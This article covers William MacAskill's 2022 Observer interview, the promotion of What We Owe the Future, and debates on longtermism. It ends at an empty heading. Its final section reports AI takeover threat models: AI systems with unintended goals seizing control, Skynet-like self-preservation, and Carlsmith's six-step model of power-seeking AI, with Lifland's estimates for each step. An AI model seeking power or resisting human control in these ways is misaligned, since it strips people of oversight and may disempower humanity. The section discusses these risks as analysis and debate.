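# William MacAskill's August 2022 Observer interview on What We Owe the Future

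## The interview and the launch of the book

On 21 August 2022 the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, published Andrew Anthony's interview with William MacAskill, a Scottish moral philosopher at the University of Oxford. The headline put the number of people still to be born at 80 trillion and added, "They need us to start protecting them." The interview marked the launch of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers about what people alive now owe to those who may live thousands or millions of years from now.

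The Observer's standfirst, the short summary under the headline, described MacAskill as giving away most of what he earns and wanting more economic growth, rather than less, to tackle global heating. It also said he believes that people today have a duty to their distant descendants, who would number 80 trillion if humanity lasted a million years at its present size. This account was written without the interview's full text, so it takes MacAskill's arguments from the book and from what he said elsewhere that summer.

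Other publications described his giving differently. The Bookseller's *William MacAskill on influencing the lives of future generations*, a trade-press interview from July, reported that he gave away a third of his salary. Bajekal's TIME cover story, *Want to Do More Good?* (2022), reported that he lived on £26,000 a year and had pledged to donate everything he earned above a set sum. These accounts need not conflict, because all the proceeds of the new book were also going to charity, and a third of his salary plus the whole income from a successful book could easily exceed half of his earnings for the year.

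### MacAskill and effective altruism in 2022

MacAskill was 35. He grew up in Glasgow as William Crouch, and at 15, after learning how many people were dying of AIDS, he decided to become wealthy and give away half his money. He studied philosophy at Cambridge and moved to Oxford for graduate work. There he met Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who had promised more than half of his future earnings to charity and wanted to find others who would do something similar. In 2009 the two launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Two years later MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, another Oxford graduate, founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good and is named after the number of hours in a working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism followed as an umbrella organization for both. Bajekal dates its founding to 2012, while others date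 it to 2011.

MacAskill became an associate professor at Oxford in 2015, aged 28, and published his first book, *Doing Good Better*, the same year. By the time of the Observer interview, he was also directing the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research and advising the Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

Effective altruism, the movement that grew up around these organisations, uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Its members compare problems by how much good is at stake, how solvable the problem is, and how little attention it gets from others. These comparisons can lead to very different causes. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for work on South Asian air quality, farm-animal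 welfare and the risks of advanced AI. More than 7,000 people had signed the ten per cent pledge by the summer of 2022, according to Bajekal, and foundations aligned with the movement had given out over $600 million in 2021, roughly four times as much as five years earlier. Most of the new money came from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

Longtermism holds that making the long-term future go better is one of the key moral priorities of our time. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the long-term future matter most in our most important choices. The book defends only the first claim. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill said he felt very confident of the weaker claim, but that the stronger one was much more controversial and he was less happy to defend it in public.

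An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term comes from Nick Bostrom, the founder of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the philosopher Crary (2023), a critic of longtermism, longtermists consider misaligned AI and engineered pathogens the most probable of these risks. Longtermists give existential risks special weight because, if humanity could not recover from a catastrophe, the loss would extend to every later generation as well as the present one.

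### The order of events

MacAskill began work on the book in 2017 with a team of researchers and wrote it full-time from 2020, when the pandemic had just arrived. In Shelf Awareness' *William MacAskill* (2022), he called Covid "a brutal reminder" of the major risks humanity faces. Oneworld won the British rights in an auction that The Bookseller described as hotly contested, and made the book a "superlead", one of the titles a publisher promotes most heavily.

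The team promoting the book began within the effective altruism movement. In the spring, on a web page titled *What We Owe The Future EA April pre order campaign*, they asked supporters to order early and offered them a chance to discuss the book with MacAskill over Zoom. The team planned a second drive, aimed at the general public, for mid-June, eight weeks before American publication.

MacAskill spent most of July giving interviews. The economist Tyler Cowen recorded *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022) for Conversations with Tyler on 7 July, and introduced MacAskill as perhaps the intellectual leader of the effective altruism movement. The Bookseller's piece came out on 15 July. Bajekal went to Oxford the same month.

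From 5 August, pieces by or about MacAskill appeared nearly every day. The New York Times put his essay "The Case for Longtermism" online that Friday and ran it on the front of its Sunday Opinion section that weekend, as Nonzero's *The Case for Shorttermism* noted in a friendly dissent. On 8 August the New Yorker published Gideon Lewis-Kraus's long profile, "The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism". Ezra Klein's podcast followed on 9 August with The New York Times' *Three Sentences That Could Change the World*, an episode structured around MacAskill's three-sentence summary of his case. TIME's cover story went online on 10 August. On 11 August Foreign Affairs released an essay by MacAskill (2022), *The beginning of history*, ahead of its September/October issue. He had also written a short version of the argument for the BBC.

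Two more long podcast episodes came out just before publication. Sam Harris's Making Sense released *How Much Does the Future Matter?* (2022) on 14 August, and 80,000 Hours released its episode on 15 August. Basic Books published the American edition on 16 August, the same day as NPR's *How can we help humans thrive trillions of years from now* (2022). In the NPR interview, MacAskill suggested, among other things, that listeners donate a tenth of their income to effective climate charities and move into work on the safe design of AI.

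Some of this coverage was bound to be favourable, since MacAskill wrote three of the pieces himself and had co-founded 80,000 Hours. Bajekal told her readers that she had signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2014 and gave about 15% of her pre-tax income, mostly to charities the movement recommends. But the favourable coverage extended well beyond people with such ties. Axios' *Effective altruism* said on 13 August that nearly all the coverage had been positive, although longtermism was highly controversial among philanthropists, and Crary later wrote of a "blitz of largely positive media attention".

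Anthony's interview came five days after American publication but eleven days before the British edition was due, so it was advance publicity for the Observer's home audience. The campaign's April page and the bookshop listing for Oneworld's hardback of MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* (2022) both give 1 September as the United Kingdom publication date.

The Guardian published Oliver Burkeman's review on 25 August, four days after the interview. Burkeman found the book both optimistic and realistic, and called it "the most inspiring book on 'ethical living' I've ever read". The publisher put that line at the top of the sales copy for the British hardback, ahead of praise from Rutger Bregman, who wrote *Humankind*.

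### How the campaign worked

MacAskill described much of the work behind the book and its publicity in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum on the day of the American launch. He wrote that he had put about three and a half times as much work into this book as into *Doing Good Better*, and that his team had contributed more work in total than he had. The team included researchers, a fact-checker, a graphic designer and an adviser on storytelling. Abie Rohrig joined once the book was written, to run the publicity. In Britain, the PR agency Riot Communications had its own campaign and was commissioning fiction writers to imagine happy futures for it.

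Early orders mattered for two reasons. First, booksellers decide how many copies to stock, and how prominently to display them, partly by looking at advance demand. MacAskill worried that they would assume his was just another philosophy book, buy a handful of copies and run out, as had happened with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after Elon Musk tweeted about it. Second, several months of pre-orders count together with first-week sales, so a book that sells steadily but slowly can enter the bestseller lists at launch. A place on a list then brings in readers who have never heard of the author.

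The team wanted what it called organic sales, meaning orders of 20 copies or fewer from individual accounts, and put off large giveaways until after the launch. *Announcing What We Owe The Future*, the forum post that opened the campaign, directed anyone who wanted 20 or more copies to Rohrig. It also advised supporters whose followers were mostly outside the movement to wait until nearer publication before posting, since few people buy a book months ahead. Barnes & Noble offered a 25% discount on orders before 22 April.

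On launch day, MacAskill told the forum that he was giving out different shop links in different media because "bookseller diversity helps with bestseller lists". He also asked for honest reviews on Amazon and Goodreads.

The team had asked forum members for ideas in the spring and received many. One person suggested offering anyone who bought more than 25 copies a two-day trip to FTX's campus, including dinner with MacAskill and Bankman-Fried. Another pointed out that bulk orders don't improve bestseller rankings, and a third warned that a place on the bestseller lists was not worth any damage to the movement's reputation. Someone also proposed advertising in the Guardian's environment section to reach young people who worry about climate change, reasoning that they already care about future generations. Nothing connects that suggestion with Anthony's interview, which was journalism rather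 than advertising, but the interview's standfirst about growth and global heating was well suited to attract the same readers.

The campaign succeeded by its own measures. One forum member had counted ten podcast appearances and eleven articles by 17 August. The book reached number 52 on Amazon's bestseller list around launch day and later became a New York Times and Sunday Times bestseller. Swedish, Dutch and Korean editions were forthcoming.

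### A broad audience and a reluctant representative

MacAskill wrote in the launch-day post that the book's "primary aim" was to introduce longtermism to a broader audience. He told a questioner that if he had been writing for effective altruists, he would have included far more on which problems come first, more numbers and rough calculations, more about AI and more deep philosophy, and spent less effort on metaphors and case studies. He wrote Chapters 2 to 7 for readers who think it crazy to believe that anyone can improve the long-term future. He said that readers who already accepted that this was possible and wanted to know the top priority would need "another few books".

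Some in the movement thought even this was the wrong message. They wanted to drop the moral philosophy and tell people how likely a catastrophe was in the coming decades, since that could alarm even people who didn't care about the distant future. MacAskill thought this was a good argument, but he saw no conflict between promoting concern for future generations and talking about how grave the near-term dangers were.

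The publicity also made MacAskill the face of the movement, which made him uneasy. Another forum member asked how far he saw himself as a representative of longtermism and how far as an independent scholar. MacAskill replied that he had "really struggled with" this. He did not think of himself as representing anyone else, and being an academic made him resist the idea. He also feared that it would entrench the notion of a single effective altruist view, when the movement was a large collection of independent thinkers who disagreed about a lot. Yet he knew that people would take what he said as the movement's position regardless, and that the New Yorker and TIME profiles and the book's success would probably make this worse. He wrote "Honestly, I don't know" about what he should do, and asked the forum for advice. In the meantime he was deciding case by case, weighing what he thought against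 how saying it would reflect on everyone else.

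## The case for longtermism and the objections to it

MacAskill states the case for longtermism in three sentences near the start of the book: future people matter, their numbers could be enormous, and "we can make their lives go better". He calls these premises simple and not particularly controversial, but says taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution".

To support the first premise, MacAskill asks readers to imagine a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail and leaves the shards there, where a child later cuts herself on them. He says it doesn't matter whether this happens next week or a century from now, because harm is harm whenever it happens. He accepts that people may give extra weight to family and friends, and that they owe something to contemporaries who have helped them, so the premise doesn't require them to treat strangers in the far future like their own children.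 He compares the future to an undiscovered civilisation at the bottom of the sea. People on land would have no ties or debts to its citizens, but should still care if waste from the land was poisoning them.

### Where the 80 trillion comes from

The Observer's headline figure of 80 trillion people yet to come supports the second premise. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000, which leaves 700,000. If each life lasts 70 years, that is enough time for 10,000 successive generations. At 8 billion people per generation, the total is 80 trillion, or ten thousand for every person alive today.

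The length of a life hardly affects the result: using today's life expectancy of 73 takes only about 3 trillion off the total. Population and the time remaining matter much more. With 70-year lives throughout, the total varies like this:

| Time remaining | People alive at any one time | Future people |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 years | 8 billion | 80 trillion |
| 700,000 years | 800 million | 8 trillion |
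| 200,000 years | 8 billion | 23 trillion |
| 500 million years | 8 billion | 57 quadrillion |

The 200,000-year figure comes from *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which used a lower estimate of how long mammal species last. The 500-million-year figure is MacAskill's cautious guess at how long the Earth will stay habitable. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gave the ratio for a typical mammal species' lifespan as a thousand to one, a tenth of the figure in the book.

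The figure of 80 trillion future people only makes sense if the present danger of extinction passes. Toby Ord has put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If every century carried a one-in-six risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last another five or six centuries, and the expected number of future people would be around 60 billion.

MacAskill answers that very long futures count for so much that even a modest chance of them is enough. A 10 per cent chance of lasting 500 million years gives humanity a life expectancy of more than 50 million years. Greaves and MacAskill add that a 50 per cent chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1 per cent chance of a much larger civilisation can multiply it by a hundred. The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on a real chance that the risk of extinction falls almost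 to zero and stays there.

### Survival and better values

The third premise is that people alive now can affect how the future goes. On the podcast, MacAskill described two ways to do this. One is to prevent extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The other is to improve the values that guide whatever civilisation survives.

The argument for preventing extinction borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a war that kills nine of the world's ten billion people, and a war that kills all ten billion. Parfit thought, unlike many people, that the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the last billion deaths also prevent all later generations from existing. MacAskill agrees, although he thinks extinction is hard to bring about. Even if a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of people, he expects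 the survivors would rebuild, since they would have modern crops and would know that farming works. He is less sure that they could industrialise again, because earlier generations have burned most of the coal that is easy to reach. He sees this as another reason, besides the climate, to leave the rest in the ground.

MacAskill assesses a change in values by how much better or worse it makes the world (significance), how long it lasts (persistence), and whether it would have happened anyway (contingency). He looked for technologies that had become permanent by accident and found "approximately zero" plausible examples. He rejected even the familiar example of the QWERTY keyboard because he found no good evidence that its rival was better. His main example is instead a moral change, the abolition of slavery.

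MacAskill argues that economic forces had not already doomed slavery, so the abolitionists' campaign mattered. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collects his evidence. Slavery was enormously profitable for Britain at the time of abolition. Slave ships took more Africans across the Atlantic between 1821 and 1830 than in any other decade except the 1780s. Compensating British slave owners cost £20 million, or 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending, and the campaign to stop other countries' slave trading cost almost 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. MacAskill traces the movement back to a handful of Quakers, and tentatively concludes that slavery might have lasted much longer without them, perhaps to the present. Alexander accepts that they ended it sooner, but doubts that it would still exist today if they had failed.

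### Growth, climate and justice

MacAskill argues that endless growth is impossible. At 2 per cent a year for ten thousand years, the world economy would grow to 10<sup>86</sup> times its present size, but there are fewer than 10<sup>67</sup> atoms within ten thousand light years of Earth. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critical review of *What We Owe the Future*, criticises endless growth in its title, but MacAskill does not defend it.

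MacAskill fears that progress will stop too early. People can already build nuclear weapons and engineer pathogens, but have few defences against either. If technology stalled at this level for thousands of years, every century would bring another chance of catastrophe. Technological progress per person is already slowing, and population growth is falling. But, as Alexander points out, nobody can be sure of speeding up the defences without also speeding up the weapons.

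The same reasoning explains the line in the Observer's standfirst about growth and global heating. MacAskill wants more innovation in clean energy, which would limit warming, reduce the fossil-fuel air pollution that kills about 3.6 million people a year, and make energy cheaper in poor countries. If innovation stalls, the world may never develop the technology to stop its emissions.

Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, found two faults in this part of the book. One is that MacAskill treats linked risks as independent. He puts the chance of a breakdown in international coordination at around one in three, and gives the same odds for prolonged stagnation. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in nine, and the chance of at least one would be five in nine. If they always occurred together, both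 chances would be one in three. Correlation therefore makes it less likely that something goes wrong, but up to three times as likely that both go wrong at once. That matters for MacAskill's optimism about recovery, because a world that can no longer cooperate is badly placed to deal with other problems. MacAskill does say that a war between great powers would raise many other risks, but Schliesser objects that he has no theory of international institutions with which to work out by how much.

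The other fault concerns injustice. MacAskill writes that warming of seven to ten degrees would be a "colossal injustice" to poor tropical countries, which have done least to cause it, and then moves on to whether it could destroy civilisation. Schliesser says this is the only place where the book confronts injustice. That seems too harsh, given how long the book spends on slavery, but Schliesser is right that MacAskill draws no conclusion about compensation. A theory that looks only at future benefits can't easily justify repairing a past wrong when the same money could do more good elsewhere. MacAskill's assurance that longtermists needn't sacrifice people alive today doesn't answer this, because avoiding further harm doesn't make up for harm already done.

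In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary objects to the whole project on political grounds, tracing the view to effective altruism and the money behind it. Crary worries that a movement built on large donations will treat the world's troubles as problems for well-funded experts and leave alone the economic and political arrangements that cause many of them. Looking a million years ahead makes this easier, because any present injustice seems small beside trillions of lives. This could be true even if MacAskill's premises were correct. His defenders can reply that the premises don't rule out political change, and that abolition was itself a political campaign against a profitable industry.

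### Whether creating happy people is good

Preventing extinction mostly benefits people who would otherwise never exist. If their absence is no loss, the largest numbers in the longtermist case disappear.

In *The New Moral Mathematics*, an August 2022 essay in Boston Review, Setiya shows how these numbers can outweigh the lives of people alive today. Suppose that 8 trillion people are still to come, based on a population a tenth of today's size. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, then saves 8 million lives in expectation, or 80 million with MacAskill's figure of 80 trillion people. Someone who simply maximises expected wellbeing should choose that tiny reduction over saving a million people alive today. By the same reasoning, they should even kill a million people to achieve it, if there were no other bad effects.

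Setiya aims this objection at utilitarianism and grants that effective altruists can respect people's rights, so they can refuse to kill the million. The first choice is harder for them to avoid, because choosing whom to help violates nobody's rights.

Setiya tries to resist the case for longtermism by appealing to neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. On this view, human extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the trillions who never come to exist add nothing to the loss. MacAskill replied to this kind of view on the podcast with the example of a child whose life would be nothing but torture. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create that child. He asked why, if a terrible life counts against creating someone, a wonderful life shouldn't count in favour.

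Neutrality also has strange consequences of its own. *Puzzles for Everyone*, a reply to Setiya on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that it makes a future utopia no better than a lifeless rock. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, gives an example with numbers:

- Two people have welfare levels of 3 and 4. Adding a third person at level 1 makes things neither better nor worse, according to neutrality.
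- A world with all three people at level 3 is better than that one, since it is more equal and has more welfare in total (9 rather than 8).
- It therefore can't be worse than the original two-person world, even though one of the original people has dropped from 4 to 3.

The newcomer has cancelled out a real loss to someone who already existed, and newcomers can cancel out gains in the same way. Steele argues that neutrality would plausibly make even world peace no better than extinction, a much bigger departure from common sense than Setiya intended.

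MacAskill favours something close to the total view, which ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's wellbeing. This view also has an uncomfortable implication, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that implying this conclusion isn't a decisive reason to reject a theory. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for the journal Utilitas, accepts that MacAskill couldn't settle such a dispute in a popular book, but objects to his calling the premises uncontroversial when many philosophers reject the total view outright. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, defends a restricted neutrality, on which extinction is in itself neither better nor worse than survival,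 and what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or will exist.

Longtermists could drop the argument about extinction and rely on improving values instead. Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper argues that preventing a future full of bad lives is important on any plausible moral view. Plant objects to this approach too. Almost any policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so over time it changes which people exist. If Bob is born instead of Angela and has a happier life than she would have had, nobody's life has gone better than it otherwise would have. MacAskill can say that the world is better with Bob in it, but then the premise that "we can make their lives go better" is not quite true, and it needs a theory about which worlds are better.

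### Whether anyone can predict distant effects

Plant doubts that the book contains any convincing case of people deliberately changing the very long run. He finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have happened, since the ideas behind other rights movements seem to have occurred to many people at around the same time. Even if the abolitionists brought it forward by 300 years, which he thinks is generous, that would be a magnificent achievement but little evidence that people can shape the next million years.

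MacAskill has a better example in carbon dioxide. Natural processes will take hundreds of thousands of years to bring its level in the air back down, and on a medium-low emissions path the sea will be ten to twenty metres higher in ten thousand years. People can therefore have effects that are both very long-lasting and predictable. But these are side effects of burning fuel that follow from chemistry and physics, so they don't show that anyone can steer moral beliefs over the same period.

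Plant also suspects that calling the present unusually important is special pleading, and notes that MacAskill himself has argued against the "hinge of history" hypothesis. In a note to the book, MacAskill explains that he argued only against the claim that this is the most influential time ever, and that he still thinks it is enormously influential.

The long-term effects of extinction are the easiest to predict because extinction is permanent. A longtermist trying to prevent it doesn't need to know what people will believe in the year 100,000. But preventing extinction is also the longtermist goal whose value depends most on whether creating happy people is good. The value of improving people's values depends on that much less, but doing so requires far more foresight.

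### Whether the weak claim needs the strong one

Plant argues that the three premises don't establish even the weak claim. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them and we can make their lives go better, but nobody concludes that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The argument needs a further premise about how much future people are missing out on. MacAskill supplied one on the podcast, where he guessed that society spends about 0.1 per cent of its resources on protecting future generations. He said it makes no practical difference yet whether the right figure is 1 per cent or 10, and that he would be "a very happy man" if spending reached 1 per cent.

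In *Selling "longtermism"* (2022), Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became one of the movement's fiercest critics, argues that MacAskill chose this mild definition for marketing reasons and kept the strange parts of the worldview from the public. MacAskill's 2019 post on definitions supports the first charge. He had originally wanted "longtermism" to mean that long-run effects matter most. He switched partly because he expected the public to like the milder idea and resist the stronger one, and because he thought wide acceptance of the milder idea would achieve most of what longtermists wanted. A less calculating reason was that environmentalists say protecting the environment is important, not that it always comes first.

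The charge of concealment is weaker. MacAskill published that reasoning on an open forum, argued for strong longtermism under his own name two years later, and told podcast listeners that he was defending only the weak form. But people who read only the book would miss a lot. Torres points out that it hardly mentions digital people, conscious minds running on computers. They account for the largest numbers in the 2021 paper, up to 10<sup>45</sup> future lives if they fill the Milky Way. MacAskill said on Reddit that he had wanted to discuss them but ran out of space. Torres suspects that MacAskill was afraid of sounding too weird, but has no direct evidence.

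The strong claim depends on those numbers. In the paper, Greaves and MacAskill define it as the claim that, in today's most important decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future begins about a hundred years from now. They support the claim by comparing costs. Mosquito nets save about 0.025 lives for every $100. Spending $250 billion on preparing for pandemics might cut the risk of extinction over the next century by 1 in 2.2 million. Assuming 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, as Thornley reports, that works out at about 200 million lives for every $100.

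What We Owe the Future, written for the general public, describes a future of 80 trillion people rather than 10<sup>24</sup>. With that smaller number, on these estimates, the same pandemic spending saves only about 0.015 lives per $100, fewer than mosquito nets do. The strong claim therefore depends on small chances of vastly larger populations, in space or on computers. Greaves and MacAskill regard this reliance on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits as one of the most pressing objections to their argument.

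The weak claim needs none of this, but Plant wonders what it adds. People already have good reasons to prevent pandemics and wars and to make AI safe, whatever they think about the far future. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, a post that rejects the strong view, replies that even ordinary longtermism calls for overwhelmingly more work on existential risk than is now under way. That is a fair answer while spending is so low. But if spending rose to 1 per cent of society's resources, a weak longtermist could decide that future generations were getting their share, while a strong longtermist would need some further reason to stop there.

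## How large a risk MacAskill thought AI was

In a forum reply to Scott Alexander in the summer of 2022, MacAskill wrote that the typical person working on existential risk, himself included, thinks the large majority of the risk comes from AI. Readers of *What We Owe the Future* could easily miss this because AI takeover is only a small part of the book, as he noted in the same reply, and his estimate of its probability is in an endnote.

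### Lock-in and takeover

The book covers two dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. One is value lock-in, in which a single value system persists for an extremely long time. Whoever controls AGI could use it to entrench their own values. Confucianism won out over rival Chinese philosophies and lasted for thousands of years, even without such technology. But rulers die, and their successors change things. Software doesn't age, and its owners can copy it exactly, so a government that relied on AGI could enforce the same values indefinitely. This could happen even if the AGI did exactly what its owner wanted.

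The other danger is AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take control from humanity. MacAskill objects to grouping this with human extinction. He argues that some takeovers would leave people alive, and that even if everyone died, the AI systems would carry on a civilisation of their own. The issue, he writes, is "not whether civilisation continues but which civilisation continues", and he calls it an open question how good or bad the AI systems' civilisation would be.

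This matters for the argument about population ethics. Someone who sees no loss in people never coming to exist may be unmoved by extinction, but still has a reason to care whether the civilisation that follows is good.

### The numbers in the endnote

In endnote 2.22, MacAskill put the chance of AI takeover this century at around 3 per cent. He thought most of the risk to humanity came from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. The same note sets out roughly four paths the world could take this century. He considered stagnation the most likely, at 35 per cent, followed by faster-than-exponential growth, perhaps driven by AI, at 30 per cent.

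MacAskill gave no direct estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, but he put the chance of explosive growth at 30 per cent and the chance of takeover at 3 per cent. Added together, these figures suggest he saw about a one-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2100, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If such AI arrived, the chance of takeover would be 3 in 33, or about 9 per cent.

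On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked MacAskill after the launch why he was relatively optimistic about AI. He gave four reasons:

- AI itself, including language models, would help a lot with making AI safe.
- Societies are very cautious about new technology, and governments are happy to slow its introduction.
- He was comparatively sceptical that AGI would come very soon, or that AI would race far past human ability once it reached it.
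- He had not found the arguments that alignment is extremely hard convincing. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend.

MacAskill expected society to react strongly as AGI approached, but he accepted that it could arrive very early or very fast, and that much of the risk came from those scenarios. His optimism therefore depended heavily on a forecast of when and how fast AGI would arrive, because caution needs time to work. He also said that he was not claiming "it's all fine", only that he was not on the "death with dignity" train. That phrase came from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment.

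### Terminator and its critics

MacAskill was much more vivid in interviews. He told 80,000 Hours that technology advances only as fast as human researchers can work, and that if AI took over the research, people alive today might see thousands of years' worth of progress. This could concentrate enormous power in one company, one country or the AI systems themselves. The skull limits the size of a human brain, but an AI system can keep adding computing power and better software, so it might quickly go from human-level intelligence to far beyond it. Such systems might be benevolent, or they might pursue goals with no moral value. He said many researchers dislike the comparison with *The Terminator*, but added, "I think we should own it."

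This is the fast scenario he told forum members he was comparatively sceptical of. The two positions are consistent, since an unlikely event can still be worth much effort to prevent, but a listener could have thought he expected it.

He used the film again in *Act now to stop Terminator future, says ethicist William MacAskill*, an interview with the British magazine Big Issue. In the film, an AI system called Skynet sees humanity as a threat and attacks first. MacAskill said many leading AI researchers have a similar worry, that systems with their own goals will want to preserve themselves and may see people as a danger.

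The interviewer pointed out that many readers would struggle to put AI ahead of global poverty or homelessness in their own country. MacAskill had told Alexander that AI risk had not tested well with the educated public, and that many people dismissed it as a "tech bro issue" or a doomsday cult. In the Big Issue interview, he argued that the problems most in the news are not necessarily the highest priorities. He considered engineered pandemics, human-level AI and a third world war at least as important as climate change, and often far more neglected.

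That is a good argument for someone choosing a career, because one more person adds more to a small field than to a crowded one. It is a weaker answer on homelessness, because a famous problem can still lack the money to solve it, and the people it affects aren't helped by the fact that fewer people work on another problem. But the complaint that AI distracts from present harms applies more to the movement's priorities than to MacAskill's book, which has little on AI takeover.

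### The case that 3 per cent was too low

Many longtermists thought MacAskill's estimate was too low. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, argued in a review on the forum in September 2022 that MacAskill had underestimated the risk of AI takeover and overestimated the risk of stagnation. Lifland was 90 per cent confident that MacAskill's figure of 3 per cent for takeover was too low, and his own estimate was 35 per cent.

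Lifland used a method from a report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who had divided the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance of the whole sequence. These are Lifland's estimates for 2100:

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at tasks that bring power | 80% | 80% |
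| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 85% | 68% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive to deploy | 75% | 51% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 90% | 46% |
| They permanently disempower all of humanity | 80% | 37% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 35% |

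Lifland had first published 40 per cent, but a reader checked the multiplication and found that he had left out one of the 0.8s.

Another reader found it suspicious that six such different questions all had answers between 75 and 95 per cent. Lifland replied that Carlsmith had started with a claim he already took seriously and split it into parts, so high probabilities were not surprising. He also thought splitting a claim into many steps can make the total too low, because people are reluctant to look overconfident about any one step. However, taking ten percentage points off every step would cut the total to about 16 per cent. Lifland said he could end up anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent on further reflection, so the figure of 35 per cent is very rough, but even 10 per cent is three times MacAskill's estimate.

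Others who had studied the question also gave higher numbers. Carlsmith first put the risk by 2070 at 5 per cent, but had raised his estimate to above 10 per cent by May 2022. Two reviewers of his report, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, gave 65 per cent and more than 77 per cent. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Lifland belonged to, gave a 25 per cent chance of takeover by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it, which may push such estimates up. But Lifland said the group had chosen its forecasters mainly for their scores and the quality of their comments, and that he had expected them to be much more sceptical.

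The gap between 3 and 35 per cent came more from disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI would be than about whether it would arrive this century. Lifland gave transformative AI an 80 per cent chance by 2100, about two and a half times the figure he inferred for MacAskill from the endnote. His numbers imply a 44 per cent chance of takeover if such AI arrives, nearly five times MacAskill's 9 per cent.

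Lifland also rejected MacAskill's distinction between takeover and extinction. He thought more than 90 per cent of takeovers would kill everyone or destroy humanity's potential just as thoroughly. An AI system could have any of a vast range of goals, and he expected most to lead to a world with almost nothing that people value.

### Stagnation and the speed of AI

Lifland put the chance of stagnation this century at 5 per cent, while MacAskill put it at 35. The joint estimate of five Samotsvety forecasters, including Lifland, was also 5 per cent, with individual answers from 1 to 10. These low estimates followed largely from their view of AI, since an 80 per cent chance of transformative AI leaves at most a 20 per cent chance of stagnation. But Lifland was more optimistic than MacAskill even about a world without such AI, because he thought countries facing stagnation would turn to technologies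 they now avoid, such as human cloning and genetic enhancement.

MacAskill and Lifland also disagreed about how long stagnation would last. MacAskill gave the example of a 90 per cent chance that it lasts a couple of centuries and a 10 per cent chance that it lasts ten thousand years, an average of more than a thousand years. Lifland expected about 600 years and put the chance of ten thousand years at less than 2 per cent. Combining the lower probability with the shorter duration, he concluded that MacAskill had overrated the extinction risk from stagnation about tenfold.

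MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that he didn't know whether it would be good for AI to advance faster, partly because faster AI could prevent stagnation and the dangers he thought came with it. If stagnation is very unlikely, that benefit mostly disappears. Lifland thought speeding up AI was bad.

### Out of step with the movement

The journalist Kelsey Piper, reviewing MacAskill's book for the magazine Asterisk, agreed with 99 per cent of his worldview but thought he was out of step with most longtermists on AI. They thought the risk was substantially higher than his estimate of 3 per cent. Current training methods give AI systems goals that developers did not program and cannot check, and most longtermists working on AI feared that people would fail to give powerful systems the goals they wanted. MacAskill thought it more likely that people would succeed but would choose goals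 based on narrow twenty-first-century values.

Piper showed that this technical disagreement changes what longtermists should do. If people can't control an AI system's goals, improving human values won't help, because the system won't share them. If they can, improving those values before they become permanent is urgent. And if AI doesn't transform the world soon, there is little longtermist reason to work on values, because later generations can change them again. Much of the book's case for moral change therefore depends on a view about AI that MacAskill spends few pages defending.

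Lifland worried about readers who joined the movement because of the book. He predicted that about a quarter of them would feel misled when they found that most people in the movement considered AI the biggest priority. He would rather have given talented students Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which has a table of the author's risk estimates. MacAskill's estimates were so easy to overlook that Lifland missed the one about AI timelines until someone commented on his draft.

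MacAskill had already told forum members that ranking priorities was outside the book's purpose, and that any ranking would go out of date quickly. That explains why the book has no list of priorities, but it doesn't justify the 3 per cent figure. He left only a short comment under Lifland's review, in which he called the review "an excellent example of constructive critical engagement", thanked Lifland for sending him a draft, and said he was too overloaded to engage fully.

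### What changed after 2022

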